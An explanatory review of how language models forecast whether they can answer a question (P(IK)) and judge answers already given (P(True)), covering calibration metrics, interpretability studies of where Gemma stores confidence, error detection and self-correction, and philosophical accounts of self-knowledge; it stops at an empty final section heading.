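# Predicting whether a language model can answer a question, and judging an answer it has already given

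## Two questions about a model's answers

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, will answer almost any question, rightly or wrongly. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to have the model also give a probability that its answer is right. Before answering, the model can make a forecast, which estimates whether it will get the question right. The literature calls this P(IK), for the probability that "I know". After answering, it can make an answer judgement, or P(True), which estimates whether that particular answer is correct.

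Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced both measures in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). Their work came from a long-term interest in honesty, since a system cannot report its confidence faithfully unless it can tell what it knows from what it does not. Their largest models did well at both tasks, although their predictions of whether they could answer a question were often poorly calibrated on new kinds of question.

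Current prompts for the two measures look much alike. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), the forecast prompt contains only the question and an instruction to estimate the chance of solving it, from 0 to 100%, without attempting a solution. The judgement prompt adds the model's answer and an instruction to estimate the probability that it is correct. For their judgements, Kadavath and colleagues gave the model the question and the proposed answer with the options "True" and "False", and used the probability it assigned to "True" rather than a written percentage. Researchers still use this method, as in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026), which puts the question, the answer and the judging prompt in different languages.

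### How one question gets many answers

Both measures depend on a model having no single fixed answer to a question. As Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, a language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). To generate text, a program draws a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This process produces answers because they are likely continuations of questions. After "Who wrote The Origin of Species?" a good model gives a high probability to "Charles", and after "Charles" a high probability to "Darwin".

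The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If "Charles" has probability 0.8, and "Darwin" has probability 0.95 after "Charles", the model will write "Charles Darwin" with probability 0.76. The remaining 0.24 belongs to other strings, some of which may also be right. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "NYC" and "New York City", two strings that mean the same thing. The probability that a model answers correctly is therefore the sum of the probabilities of all the correct wordings.

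The probabilities also depend on a setting called temperature, which sharpens or flattens them before each draw. At temperature 1 they stay as the model produced them. If three one-token answers have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, then at temperature 0.5 these become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the most likely answer approaches 1. How often a model answers a question correctly therefore depends on the temperature. Kadavath and colleagues set it to 1.

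### What each measure is trying to hit

Let p(a | q) be the probability that the model gives answer a to question q, and let correct(q, a) be 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. An answer judgement is an estimate of correct(q, a) for a single answer. A forecast is an estimate of the success rate, which takes in every answer the model might give:

success rate(q) = Σₐ p(a | q) × correct(q, a)

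Nobody can list every possible answer to an open question, so researchers estimate the model's success rate by sampling several answers and calculating the share that are correct. Kadavath and colleagues drew 30 samples per question. With multiple-choice questions, sampling is unnecessary because the success rate is the probability that the model assigns to the correct option. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) used this method in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*.

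One of the 2022 prompts contains the question "Who was the third president of the United States?" Suppose a model answers it thirty times, giving Thomas Jefferson 18 times, James Monroe 9 times and John Adams 3 times. Jefferson is right, so the estimated success rate is 18/30, or 0.6, with a standard error of about 0.09. A good forecast for this question is 0.6, while a good judge of answers gives nearly 1 to Jefferson and nearly 0 to Monroe and Adams.

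The forecast and the judgement have different targets because they are based on different information. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) define the forecast as the probability of a correct answer given the question alone, and the judgement as that probability given the question, the reasoning and the answer. They stress that the two are "not two copies of the same scalar", so they train the forecast against the share of sampled answers that are correct, and the judgement against whether the one answer given is correct.

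A simple identity nevertheless ties the measures together. Weight each ideal judgement by how often the model gives that answer, and the sum is the success rate:

0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.6

For ideal judgements this is true by definition. For imperfect ones it tests whether the model's estimates are coherent. Under the rules of probability, an estimate made before seeing some evidence should equal the average of the estimates that would follow it, and *Martingale Score* (2025) treats this as a condition of rational belief. Here the evidence is the answer itself. Suppose a cautious judge gives 0.8 to Jefferson and 0.1 to each of the other answers. Its average over the thirty samples is 0.52, so a forecast of 0.9 from the same model would contradict its own judgements. An observer could detect this without knowing any American history.

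Agreement between the forecast and the average judgement proves much less. A model that was certain Monroe came third would give 1 to Monroe and 0 to every other answer. Its average judgement would be 0.3, and a forecast of 0.3 would match it exactly even though both were wrong.

Anyone who has the judgements and the frequencies can use the identity to calculate the forecast, but they can't work out the judgements from the forecast alone. A forecast of 0.6, for example, doesn't show which answer is correct. The forecast depends on historical facts, which determine which answers are correct, and on how often this model gives each answer.

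### Why a success rate is not yet knowledge

A model can often answer a question correctly without understanding it, so a success rate of 0.6 doesn't mean that the model "60% knows" the answer. Kadavath and colleagues credit the AI researcher Owain Evans with the example of asking a model to name a composite integer between 1 and 100, meaning a whole number that is the product of two smaller ones. Of those 100 numbers, 74 are composite, since 25 are prime and 1 is neither. A model that ignored the word "composite" and named integers in that range at random would therefore be right 74% of the time. A forecast of 0.74 for its success rate would be exactly correct, even though the model might have no idea what a composite number is.

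Philosophers have long distinguished lucky guesses from knowledge. *Defining Knowledge* (2024) applies five philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models. It notes that even the most permissive definition, knowledge as true belief, excludes lucky guesses because a guess is not a belief. Answer judgements do better on Evans's case. A model that gave high probabilities to 91 (7 × 13) and 87 (3 × 29) and low ones to 89 and 97 would show some grasp of the concept, even if it had picked the numbers carelessly.

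The consistency of a model's answers also doesn't distinguish knowledge from luck. Yax and colleagues measure output consistency, the degree to which a model concentrates its probability on one answer, from 0 for an even spread to 1 for a single answer every time. The model that names random integers has an output consistency of 0 but a success rate of 0.74. A model that always answered "Monroe" to the presidents question would have an output consistency of 1 but a success rate of 0.

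The two quantities also differ in practice on questions with several right answers. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) reports that as the number of right answers rose, models' accuracy went up while most measures of their confidence went down. Measures that count agreement among samples go down because a model that spreads its samples over five correct answers scores low on them, as an unsure model does.

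A success rate can also mislead in the opposite direction, by being near zero when the model in some sense knows the answer. Gekhman and colleagues gave three open-weight models about 1,700 factual questions, such as who married whom or who wrote a given book, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They then trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to score candidate answers. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Whether this counts as knowledge depends on the definition. They define knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones, which a success rate does not measure. The finding fits a theoretical argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that producing valid text is harder than classifying text as valid.

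### Scoring the probabilities

It is hard to judge a probability from a single answer. If a model gives a 0.7 probability that its answer is right and the answer is wrong, the estimate may still have been reasonable. Researchers therefore score many probabilities together and assess them on two different properties.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, gives the example of ten predictions made with confidence 0.7. The model is calibrated at that level if seven are right, but not if only four are. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures miscalibration as a single number, where zero is perfect. To compute it, the analyst sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions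 in its bin.

The other quality is discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, describe it as the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. For example, if two correct answers have confidences of 0.9 and 0.6, and two incorrect ones have 0.7 and 0.2, the correct answer has the higher confidence in three of the four correct-incorrect pairs. The AUROC is therefore 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

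The Brier score depends on both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Lower scores are better, and a model that always states a probability of 0.5 scores 0.25.

The thirty answers about the third president show how much the results of these measures can differ. The table gives scores for the ideal judge, the cautious judge from above, and a flat judge that gives every answer 0.6.

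| Judge | Jefferson (18 samples) | Monroe (9) | Adams (3) | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cautious | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.16 | 1 | 0.028 |
| Flat | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 |

The flat judge is as well calibrated as the ideal one and better calibrated than the cautious one, but it is useless for deciding which answer to believe. Finlay and colleagues similarly warn that a model can look well calibrated if it gives its average accuracy as its confidence on every question. ECE also depends on the bins. Putting all thirty of the cautious judge's probabilities into a single bin lowers its ECE from 0.16 to 0.08. The estimator is also biased, and *V-ECE* (2026) notes that it tends to overstate the true calibration error. A low ECE is therefore hard to interpret without an AUROC or a Brier score.

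A forecast of 0.6 for the presidents question is exactly right, but scoring it against the thirty individual answers gives 0.24, the same as the flat judge, because a forecast cannot distinguish between answers that do not exist yet. It should be compared with the success rate instead. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in the position paper *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, define the target as the average correctness of repeated samples, and point out that the model cannot compute it alone because somebody has to supply the right answers. Kadavath and colleagues simplified further for their AUROC and Brier scores. They counted a question as one the model "knows" if more than half of its samples were correct, so the model that names random integers counts as knowing how to name a composite number.

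### The world and the model

Kadavath and colleagues wrote that judging an answer addresses a question about the world, whereas the forecast is "really a question about the model", because different models can answer different questions. The model may have produced the answer "Monroe", but whether Monroe was the third president doesn't depend on the model, and anyone can check it in an encyclopedia. The right forecast varies by model, and is 0.97 for one that answers "Jefferson" 29 times in 30.

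The distinction between the two questions is less firm than it seems. In a footnote to the same passage, they conceded that a model trained to predict whether it can answer a question might be learning how hard the question is in general, which would predict other models' success nearly as well. Judging an answer could also draw on more than the facts, because the same model produced the answer, and some trace of how it did so might inform the judgement.

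There is also no agreed standard for deciding whether either measure shows that a model knows anything about itself. Pres and colleagues call calibration "a form of introspective self-description", which would make an accurate forecast a kind of self-report. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on whether models can monitor their own thinking, finds no clear definition of that ability and mixed results on whether models recognise the limits of their knowledge. A model might score very well on both measures merely by being good at checking facts and estimating difficulty.

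## How a model judges an answer it has already given

### From an answer to a probability

An answer judgement takes two runs of the same model, one to produce an answer and one to assess it. Kadavath and colleagues followed these steps:

1. Give the model the question and sample one answer at temperature 1. For the third president, this might be "James Monroe".
2. Write a new prompt that contains the question, the proposed answer and the options "(A) True" and "(B) False".
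3. End the prompt with "The proposed answer is:", so that the model is very likely to continue with "(A)" or "(B)".
4. Read the probability that the model gives to "(A)". This is P(True).

The model doesn't need to write anything in the second run. The lettered options put the probability of a favourable verdict on one letter. If the model replied in its own words, that probability would spread across "True", "Yes", "Correct" and many other wordings.

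Kadavath and colleagues point out that language models usually have no explicit way to distinguish text they wrote from text someone else supplied. A researcher can therefore put any answer where the model's own answer would go, including one from another model or an answer key.

They settled on this format after trying multiple-choice questions with lettered options. Their largest models were well calibrated on those questions, but such questions only require a model to weigh the options against each other. To test whether a model could assess each option on its own, they replaced the last option with "none of the above". Accuracy and calibration both fell sharply, and even the largest model, with 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), chose the new option too rarely. It did much better when asked whether a single answer was true or false. On a mixture of correct answers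 and randomly chosen wrong ones from BIG Bench, a large collection of test tasks, its probabilities were well calibrated except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident.

### What helped and what hurt in 2022

People had written the answers in that test. Kadavath and colleagues then asked models to judge their own answers to trivia questions, arithmetic problems, missing words in stories, maths word problems and short programming tasks. Most of their models had been trained only to continue text, not to act as chat assistants.

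Models judged their answers poorly "zero-shot", without worked examples from the task. They gave typical samples a P(True) close to 50%, which is badly calibrated. The largest model's scores still separated right answers from wrong ones noticeably, so the scale of the scores was more of a problem than their order. Adding twenty worked examples from the same task to the prompt, each with a question, an answer and the correct verdict, made the scores reasonably well calibrated. The examples improved AUROC less than calibration.

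Showing the model more of its own attempts also helped. The prompt listed five sampled answers, including the one to be judged, and then asked whether that one was true. This improved performance significantly on tasks with short answers, but less on programs and word problems, where answers are long.

One reason may be that the list shows how often the model gives each answer. Kadavath and colleagues wrote six worked examples for this format. Every answer marked true appears three times among the five samples, and every answer marked false appears once, so a model could reproduce the verdicts by counting. That would make P(True) partly a measure of output consistency, which can be high even for wrong answers. Counting would also help less with long answers such as programs, because two correct programs are rarely identical.

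Kadavath and colleagues expected a model's own samples to be harder to judge than answers written by people. A model's samples are answers that it finds plausible, so they may lie close to its boundary between true and false, or the model may be overconfident about them. The researchers had models of each size judge answers from models of every other size. Samples from smaller models were easier to judge, whichever model did the judging, and larger models were better judges. This suggests that an answer is harder to judge when its mistakes are more plausible. The results don't show that models favour an answer because they wrote it.

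Despite these difficulties, P(True) was a useful filter. When Kadavath and colleagues kept only the answers with a P(True) above 0.5, accuracy was substantially higher than across all answers, and the gap grew with model size. Larger models give better answers, and their mistakes should be harder to spot, so the growing gap suggests that judging improved faster than answering.

### Two possible sources of confidence

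The 2022 results show that P(True) carries information about whether an answer is right, but they don't show where in the model that information comes from. Neuroscientists ask a similar question about people's confidence in their choices. In the simplest account, confidence is read from the same signal that determines the choice. For example, someone deciding whether dots on a screen are drifting left or right gathers evidence for each direction and picks the one with more. The larger the difference in evidence, the more confident they are.

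This account has trouble explaining why people often notice a mistake just after making it. If the evidence favoured "left" strongly enough to produce the answer "left", the same evidence can't also favour "right". Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, proposed that confidence comes from a separate inference about the decision, based on information that only partly overlaps with the information that drove the choice. They describe this as "computationally equivalent to inferring the performance of another actor". This kind of inference can happen whenever the states behind a decision and the states behind the confidence are separate in space or time.

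Their model predicts that people's actions inform their confidence, because an action is new evidence about what they decided. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* supports this with two experiments in which people's confidence tracked their accuracy more efficiently when information about their action was available. In one, overall confidence was also lower when people gave it after responding, as the model predicts.

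A language model chooses its answer using token probabilities. Suppose a model gives "Monroe" a probability of 0.5, "Jefferson" 0.4 and "Adams" 0.1. At temperature 0 it answers "Monroe". If its confidence is read from these same probabilities, its confidence in "Monroe" is 0.5, higher than in any other answer. If the model instead evaluated the finished answer separately, it could give "Monroe" 0.2 and "Jefferson" 0.7. The model could conclude that it had chosen the wrong president only from the separate evaluation.

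A model that judges its answers only by their token probabilities can still reject some of them, because when there are many possible answers, even the most likely one may have a probability of only 0.2. A model's rejections therefore show that it has a separate evaluation signal only if they also depend on something other than token probabilities.

Neuroscientists such as Fleming and Daw call confidence "first-order" if it comes from the signal that made the choice, and "second-order" if it comes from a separate evaluation. Other writers use "second-order" for any judgement about one's own mental state. The review *Metacognition*, for example, says that second-order judgements often concern how certain a first-order mental state is. In Fleming and Daw's sense, the terms describe only where the confidence comes from, so a judgement that Monroe was not the third president is second-order if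 it comes from a separate evaluation, even though it is entirely about American history.

### Where one model stores its confidence

Most commercial systems don't provide their token probabilities, so users often ask a chatbot to state its confidence in words or numbers. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (March 2026), Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind investigated how a model arrives at such a statement. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, whose internal activity outsiders can inspect and alter. They showed it trivia questions with answers it had given earlier and asked it to choose one of ten confidence classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", without any reasoning. As with P(True), the model is asked to judge its answer, but here it writes out its confidence. Gemma's ratings were moderately informative, with an AUROC of 0.71 and an ECE of 0.12.

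The model might work out its confidence only when asked for it, or it might do so while processing the answer and store the result for later. These possibilities can be distinguished because of how language models process text. A model turns each token into a list of numbers, its activations, and updates them through a stack of layers (Gemma 3 27B has 62). At each layer, a token can draw on information from earlier tokens through attention, but never from later ones. In the prompt, the answer is followed by a line break and then the request for a rating, so any confidence present at the line break must have formed before the request.

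Kumaran and colleagues put the earlier answer into the prompt instead of having the model generate it again. Activations at the line break depend only on the text up to that point, so they are the same whether the model has just produced the answer or a researcher has pasted it in, provided the rest of the preceding text is also the same. But Gemma gave its original answers under a different prompt, which began with the confidence instructions. The experiments therefore reproduce the state of a model that has just given the answer after the new prompt, not its state in the original run. Gemma's confidence ratings were fairly stable across the two runs, with a correlation of 0.63.

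The first experiment used steering, which means adding a chosen pattern to a model's activations. To find the pattern for confidence, Kumaran and colleagues took 25 correct answers that Gemma had rated "Almost certain" and 25 correct answers that it had rated "No chance", and subtracted the average activations of the second group from those of the first. Because all the answers were correct, the difference reflected confidence, not correctness. Adding the pattern at the line break raised the ratings, and subtracting it lowered them. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25. Steering also worked at the colon just before the rating, but in layers 30 to 35. It had no effect at the token right after the line break.

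They then tested whether the state at the line break could restore the model's lost confidence. They replaced the answer's tokens with averages from other questions, and Gemma's confidence fell to the lowest class. Next, they put back the original activations at the line break in a single layer, a technique called patching, and this recovered about 24% of the lost confidence. Patching the next token recovered none. A partial recovery is unsurprising because the damaged answer still affected every other position and layer.

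The line break seems to hold information about the model's confidence, not only a summary of the answer from which the model works out its confidence later. Kumaran and colleagues tested this by swapping line-break activations between questions. Gemma's rating fell when a high-confidence question received activations from a low-confidence one, and rose when the swap went the other way, even though the question and answer in the prompt had not changed. If the line break held only a summary, replacing it would disrupt the rating in much the same way whether the replacement came from a high-confidence or a low-confidence question. Swaps between questions with similar confidence measured this general disruption, and the shifts in rating were larger.

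A final set of experiments blocked attention between particular tokens to trace how confidence reaches the rating. With a short prompt asking for a rating from 0 to 9, blocking the final colon's attention to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than a control did. Blocking the colon's attention to the line break changed about 21%, with the largest effect in layers 30 to 36. Blocking the line break's attention to the answer changed about 20%, in layers 22 to 28. Confidence thus seems to pass from the answer to the line break and then to the colon.

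The route was less clear with the longer prompt. Blocking the direct link from the line break to the colon had no effect, probably because the information could travel through the more than one hundred tokens in between. Blocking the links from the line break to all later tokens changed only about 20% of ratings, which is evidence for other routes. Kumaran and colleagues regard storage at the line break as the dominant mechanism, but not the only one.

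To find out what the stored signal contains, they summarised the answer's token probabilities in six ways, including the average, the lowest and the spread. Together these summaries explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, and activations at the line break explained a further 38%. Gemma's stated confidence therefore reflects more than how probable the answer's words were. Interventions at the colon just before the answer, where the model produces the probabilities for the first answer token, also left the ratings unchanged.

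The 38% needs careful interpretation because it comes from a probe, which can find information that the model doesn't use. Kumaran and colleagues could read confidence from tokens where their interventions had no effect. The figure also comes from layer 40, whereas steering and swapping at the line break worked best between layers 21 and 26.

Gemma's stated confidence and the average token probability measure different things. On these questions, the average token probability, which is the simpler measure, separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.75 compared with 0.71 for stated confidence.

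The main pattern also appeared with maths problems and multiple-choice questions, and in Qwen 2.5 7B, a smaller model from another developer. In a model that reasons before answering, confidence was present throughout the reasoning trace.

### Detecting and correcting errors

A separate evaluation signal should let a model catch some of its mistakes. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues tested this in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (April 2026). Gemma answered 7,227 trivia questions and rated its confidence. They then showed it each question with its own answer, asked whether the answer was correct (Y or N), and finally asked for the correct answer. The temperature was 0 throughout, so random sampling couldn't explain a changed answer.

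Gemma endorsed 98% of its correct answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. At those rates, out of 1,000 questions, it would answer 755 correctly and 245 incorrectly. It would endorse about 740 of the right answers and 167 of the wrong ones, so an endorsed answer is right about 82% of the time. Endorsement adds little information, since 75.5% of all answers are right. Gemma would reject about 15 right answers and 78 wrong ones, so a rejected answer is wrong about 84% of the time. Rejection is much more informative, but Gemma rejects only about 9% of its answers.

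The same calculation gives different results for other models and tasks. Kumaran and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen 2.5 7B, and with Gemma on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). On MNLI they analysed only the neutral cases, because Gemma endorsed nearly all its answers in the others.

| Test | First answers right | Right answers endorsed | Wrong answers endorsed | Endorsed answers that are right | Rejected answers that are wrong | Right after self-correction |
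|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, trivia | 75.5% | 98% | 68% | 82% | 84% | 79.2% |
| Qwen, trivia | 58.5% | 95% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 63.2% |
| Gemma, MNLI neutral cases | 59.4% | 55% | 34% | 70% | 50% | 66.1% |

On the MNLI cases, a rejected answer was as likely to be right as wrong. Gemma was also more confident, on average, in the wrong answers it endorsed than in the right ones. A model that detects its errors well on trivia may therefore not do so on other tasks.

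Self-correction raised Gemma's trivia score from 75.5% to 79.2%. Gemma's verdict on a wrong answer largely determined whether it changed that answer. It changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27% of those it had endorsed. In all, it changed 856 wrong answers, and about a third of the new answers were right. These roughly 280 corrections are close to the overall gain of about 270 questions. The gain was small mainly because Gemma missed most of its errors and fixed only a minority of those it tried to change.

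Token probabilities were almost useless for predicting which of its wrong answers Gemma would reject, with an AUROC of about 0.5. Gemma's earlier stated confidence did better, at a little over 0.7, and a probe at the line break after the answer reached 0.96. These results are much stronger evidence for a separate evaluation signal than the rejections alone, because token probabilities would have predicted the rejections if Gemma had simply rejected its least probable answers.

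Across all answers, the probe's score had a correlation of 0.91 with the strength of Gemma's later verdict, although the instruction to check the answer comes after the line break. Its correlation with whether the answer was right was only 0.46, so the state after the answer predicts Gemma's verdict much better than it predicts correctness.

Kumaran and colleagues compare producing an answer to recall in human memory, and checking it to recognition. A person who can't recall a name may still recognise that a suggested one is wrong. The analogy also fits a finding by Gekhman and colleagues that a probe can rank a right answer above wrong ones even when the model never produces the right one.

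The probe seems to detect more than how hard a question is. Kumaran and colleagues estimated Gemma's success rate on each question from 20 samples. After they took this rate into account, the probe still improved predictions of whether Gemma would change its answer and whether its second answer would be right. They also found that the direction in the activations that predicts the verdict is almost perpendicular to the one that predicts the success rate. This is weak evidence, because two random directions in a space with 5,376 dimensions are also almost perpendicular.

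The probe also weakly predicted which corrections would succeed, with an AUROC of 0.61 among the wrong answers that Gemma changed. Stated confidence and the strength of the verdict were no better than chance. So Gemma's activations held some information, absent from its outputs, about whether it could fix a mistake.

Patching confirmed that the model's state after the answer can drive its verdict. Kumaran and colleagues measured error detection with d′, a sensitivity measure that is 0 when a judge can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Scrambling the answer reduced d′ from 1.17 to 0.09, and restoring the original state at the line break alone raised it to 0.89. Removing the information at the line break while leaving the answer intact did not reduce d′. The answer's last token carries much of the same signal. At layer 27, removing information from the last token reduced d′ to 0.82,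 and removing it from both the last token and the line break reduced d′ to 0.31. The line break therefore holds a copy of the evaluation that is sufficient for error detection but not necessary.

In another test, on 1,929 questions, Gemma judged wrong answers written by GPT-4o. It endorsed 31% of the plausible ones, 11% of those that were on topic but clearly wrong, and 2% of the unrelated ones. It endorsed its own wrong answers to the same questions much more often, 59% of the time.

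These results don't show that Gemma is biased towards its own answers, because its own errors occur only on questions it got wrong, whereas the planted errors covered all the questions, including many it could answer. An unbiased Gemma might endorse 59% of planted errors on questions it gets wrong and none on the rest. If it got about a quarter of the questions wrong, it would then endorse only about 15% of planted errors overall, which is less than the 31% of plausible ones it actually endorsed.

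Gemma's corrections support this explanation. When it changed a planted answer, its replacement was right 83 to 89% of the time, compared with about a third of the time when it changed its own wrong answer, so it could often have answered the planted questions correctly from the start. Different wording also complicates the comparison, because the prompt called a planted answer "The candidate's answer", while the main experiment used "Your answer". A cleaner test would give the model the same wrong answers to the same questions and change only the label.

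### What changes when the verdict is due

Jang, Lee and colleagues (October 2026) found in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* that asking a model for a verdict on its answer adds something. It should add little if Gemma's verdict is largely settled by the end of the answer. They studied four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, in 14 combinations of model and dataset. For each combination they built a simple probe, called a readout, that scores an activation by its position along the line between the average activation for right answers and the average for wrong ones.

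The readout's AUROC was 0.741 at the last token of the answer, 0.812 after the question "Is the proposed answer correct?", and 0.818 just before the verdict. The final figure was higher than the first in all 14 combinations. Pushing the activations along the readout's direction shifted the model towards saying "correct", so that direction had some influence on the verdict.

This is compatible with the model forming its confidence beforehand. An AUROC of 0.741 is about three quarters of the way from chance to the final figure. That figure of 0.741 may also understate what the model had stored, because Jang and colleagues measured activations in the final layer, where they mainly serve to predict the next token. Kumaran and colleagues found that the stored signal took effect in the middle layers, at the line break after the answer.

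The studies also measured different things. Kumaran and colleagues trained their probes to predict the model's ratings and verdicts, while Jang and colleagues trained theirs to predict whether the answer was right. A model's verdict can be largely settled before the clearest information about the truth is available in its final layer.

The rise may partly reflect a change in how the model encodes its judgement. Jang and colleagues fitted a new readout at each point. When they instead applied the direction from the end of the answer at later points, its AUROC didn't improve (0.703 after the question and 0.730 before the verdict). The request therefore doesn't simply amplify the earlier signal. The model may convert what it has stored into a form suited to answering, or it may evaluate the answer further. The attention-blocking experiments don't exclude further evaluation, because in a long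 prompt the request's tokens could contribute to it. Reading the same middle layers at the line break and again after the request would help decide between these explanations.

Jang and colleagues mainly wanted to separate a model's judgement from the way it has to express it. If a prompt asks "Is the proposed answer incorrect?", a model that considers the answer right should say "No". With this question, the AUROC fell from 0.788 to 0.665 for the models' verdicts and from 0.815 to 0.650 for a readout fitted under the ordinary question. Either the models judged the answers less well, or they had the same judgement and failed to express it.

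To find out which, the researchers gave each model the same answer under different instructions, such as replying "Yes" or "No", or "A" or "B". They subtracted one set of activations from the other. As the answer was the same in both cases, the differences came from the instruction. Most of them lay along a few directions, typically about eight, which together form what the researchers call the expression subspace. Finding these directions requires no information about which answers are right, which is why the method is "label-free". If w is the direction of the readout and the columns of E are the directions of the subspace, the corrected readout is

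w′ = w − EEᵀw

The correction removes the part of the readout that lies within the subspace. Jang and colleagues had not used the negated question to find the subspace, but the corrected readout had an AUROC of 0.802 under it, almost as high as under the ordinary question. The method worked nearly as well when they told models to say "No" for a correct answer, raising the readout's AUROC from 0.640 to 0.781.

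They then fitted the readout to each model's ordinary verdicts and looked at cases where the model contradicted itself when asked the negated question. The corrected readout still predicted the ordinary verdict with an AUROC of 0.953. In these cases, the negated question had changed only how the model expressed its judgement.

Halfway through the layers, the uncorrected readout worked about equally well under all the instructions, with an AUROC of about 0.78. Nine tenths of the way through, its AUROC was 0.813 under the ordinary question but 0.632 under the negated one. A poor P(True) can therefore come from a model that has judged the answer well but fails to turn that judgement into the right word. The scores near 50% in 2022 may have had a similar cause, since they separated right answers from wrong ones better than they matched how often the answers were actually right.

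Jang and colleagues also tested whether the readout depends on who wrote the answer. They fitted it to a model's judgements of its own answers and applied it to the same model's judgements of another model's answers. Its AUROC was within 0.009 of the AUROC of a readout fitted directly to those answers. For answers taken from the datasets, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.89, which fits the 2022 observation that a model's own samples are harder to judge. The signal behind an answer judgement seems to be much the same whoever wrote the answer, which leaves open whether it involves any self-knowledge.

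## Whether judging one's own answer is more than checking a fact

Whether an answer is correct doesn't depend on who gave it, even when a model is judging its own answer and may seem to be examining itself. Kadavath and colleagues therefore treated P(True) as a question about the world.

The phrase "my answer" adds one claim about the model, that it gave this particular answer. The P(True) prompt already quotes the answer, so the model only has to judge whether it is true. A model usually has no explicit marker for its own words, so it could give "Monroe" the same probability whether the answer came from itself, another model or a quiz book. On this account, P(True) is ordinary fact-checking of an answer that happens to be the model's own.

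### Looking at the world to learn what one believes

People also answer some questions about their own beliefs by thinking about the world rather than their own minds. The philosopher Gareth Evans gave an example in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). Someone who is asked "Do you think there is going to be a third world war?" considers the same evidence, such as what armies and governments are doing, as someone who is asked "Will there be a third world war?" Philosophers call this "transparency" because one looks through the question about belief to the question about the world.

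Later philosophers disagreed about why this works. Richard Moran argues in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) that people can know their beliefs this way because they make up their minds by weighing reasons. Someone who infers from their own behaviour that they believe something knows it only as an observer would. Alex Byrne, in *Transparency and Self-Knowledge* (2018), describes an inference from the world to oneself that follows the rule "if p, believe that you believe that p". The rule works even for people who are wrong about the world. Someone who mistakenly thinks that Monroe was the third president can apply the rule and correctly conclude that they believe it.

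"Monroe was the third president" and "my answer, Monroe, is correct" are either both true or both false. "I believe that Monroe was the third president" can be true even though Monroe was the fifth. On Byrne's account, a person takes a further step to get from the claim about Monroe to the belief about themselves. A model can respond to a P(True) prompt without taking that step.

P(True) can therefore be evidence of what a model believes even if the model doesn't represent that it believes anything. An examiner who reads "Jefferson was the third president" on a test learns something about the candidate's beliefs, although the candidate wrote only about American history. Similarly, a P(True) of 0.95 for "Jefferson" is evidence that the model believes Jefferson was the third president. The evidence is about the model judging the answer, so if Gemma accepts an answer that GPT-4o wrote, researchers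 learn what Gemma believes, not what GPT-4o believes.

Asking the model "Do you believe your answer?" instead wouldn't show whether it represents its own beliefs, because it could respond by considering the same facts. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) accept that a transparent procedure of this kind is one way to gain self-knowledge, but they regard it as indirect and much easier to establish than a dedicated ability to inspect one's own internal states.

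An answer is also evidence of what a model believes, so a model that rejects its own answer provides conflicting evidence. Random sampling can explain some of these cases. At temperature 1, a model may output "Adams" even though it assigns "Jefferson" a higher probability, and then reject "Adams". But Gemma also rejected about 9% of its trivia answers when Kumaran and colleagues set the temperature to 0. A person who did this might have thought about the question again. Gemma could likewise have checked the facts again, through a different process from the one that produced the answer. It could do this without representing that it had once believed something else.

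### The authorship test

If P(True) is ordinary fact-checking, it should not depend on who wrote the answer. One way to test this is to keep the question and answer fixed and change only what the prompt indicates about the author. Another is to have both the model that wrote the answer and a different model judge it.

If a judge gives higher ratings when it appears to be the author, but its ratings don't become more accurate, it is biased. If it judges its own answers more accurately than an equally capable outsider does, it may have information that the outsider lacks. If neither happens, fact-checking is enough to explain how it judges its own answers.

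Comparing accuracy fairly takes some care, because some models are better judges and some models' answers are easier to judge. Let S(j, a) be the AUROC of judge j on answers by author a. For two models A and B, the average advantage on their own answers is

own-answer advantage = ½ [S(A, A) + S(B, B) − S(A, B) − S(B, A)]

Each model appears equally often with a plus and a minus sign, both as judge and as author, so general differences in judging skill and in the difficulty of the answers cancel out.

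### Judging one's own answers and other models' answers

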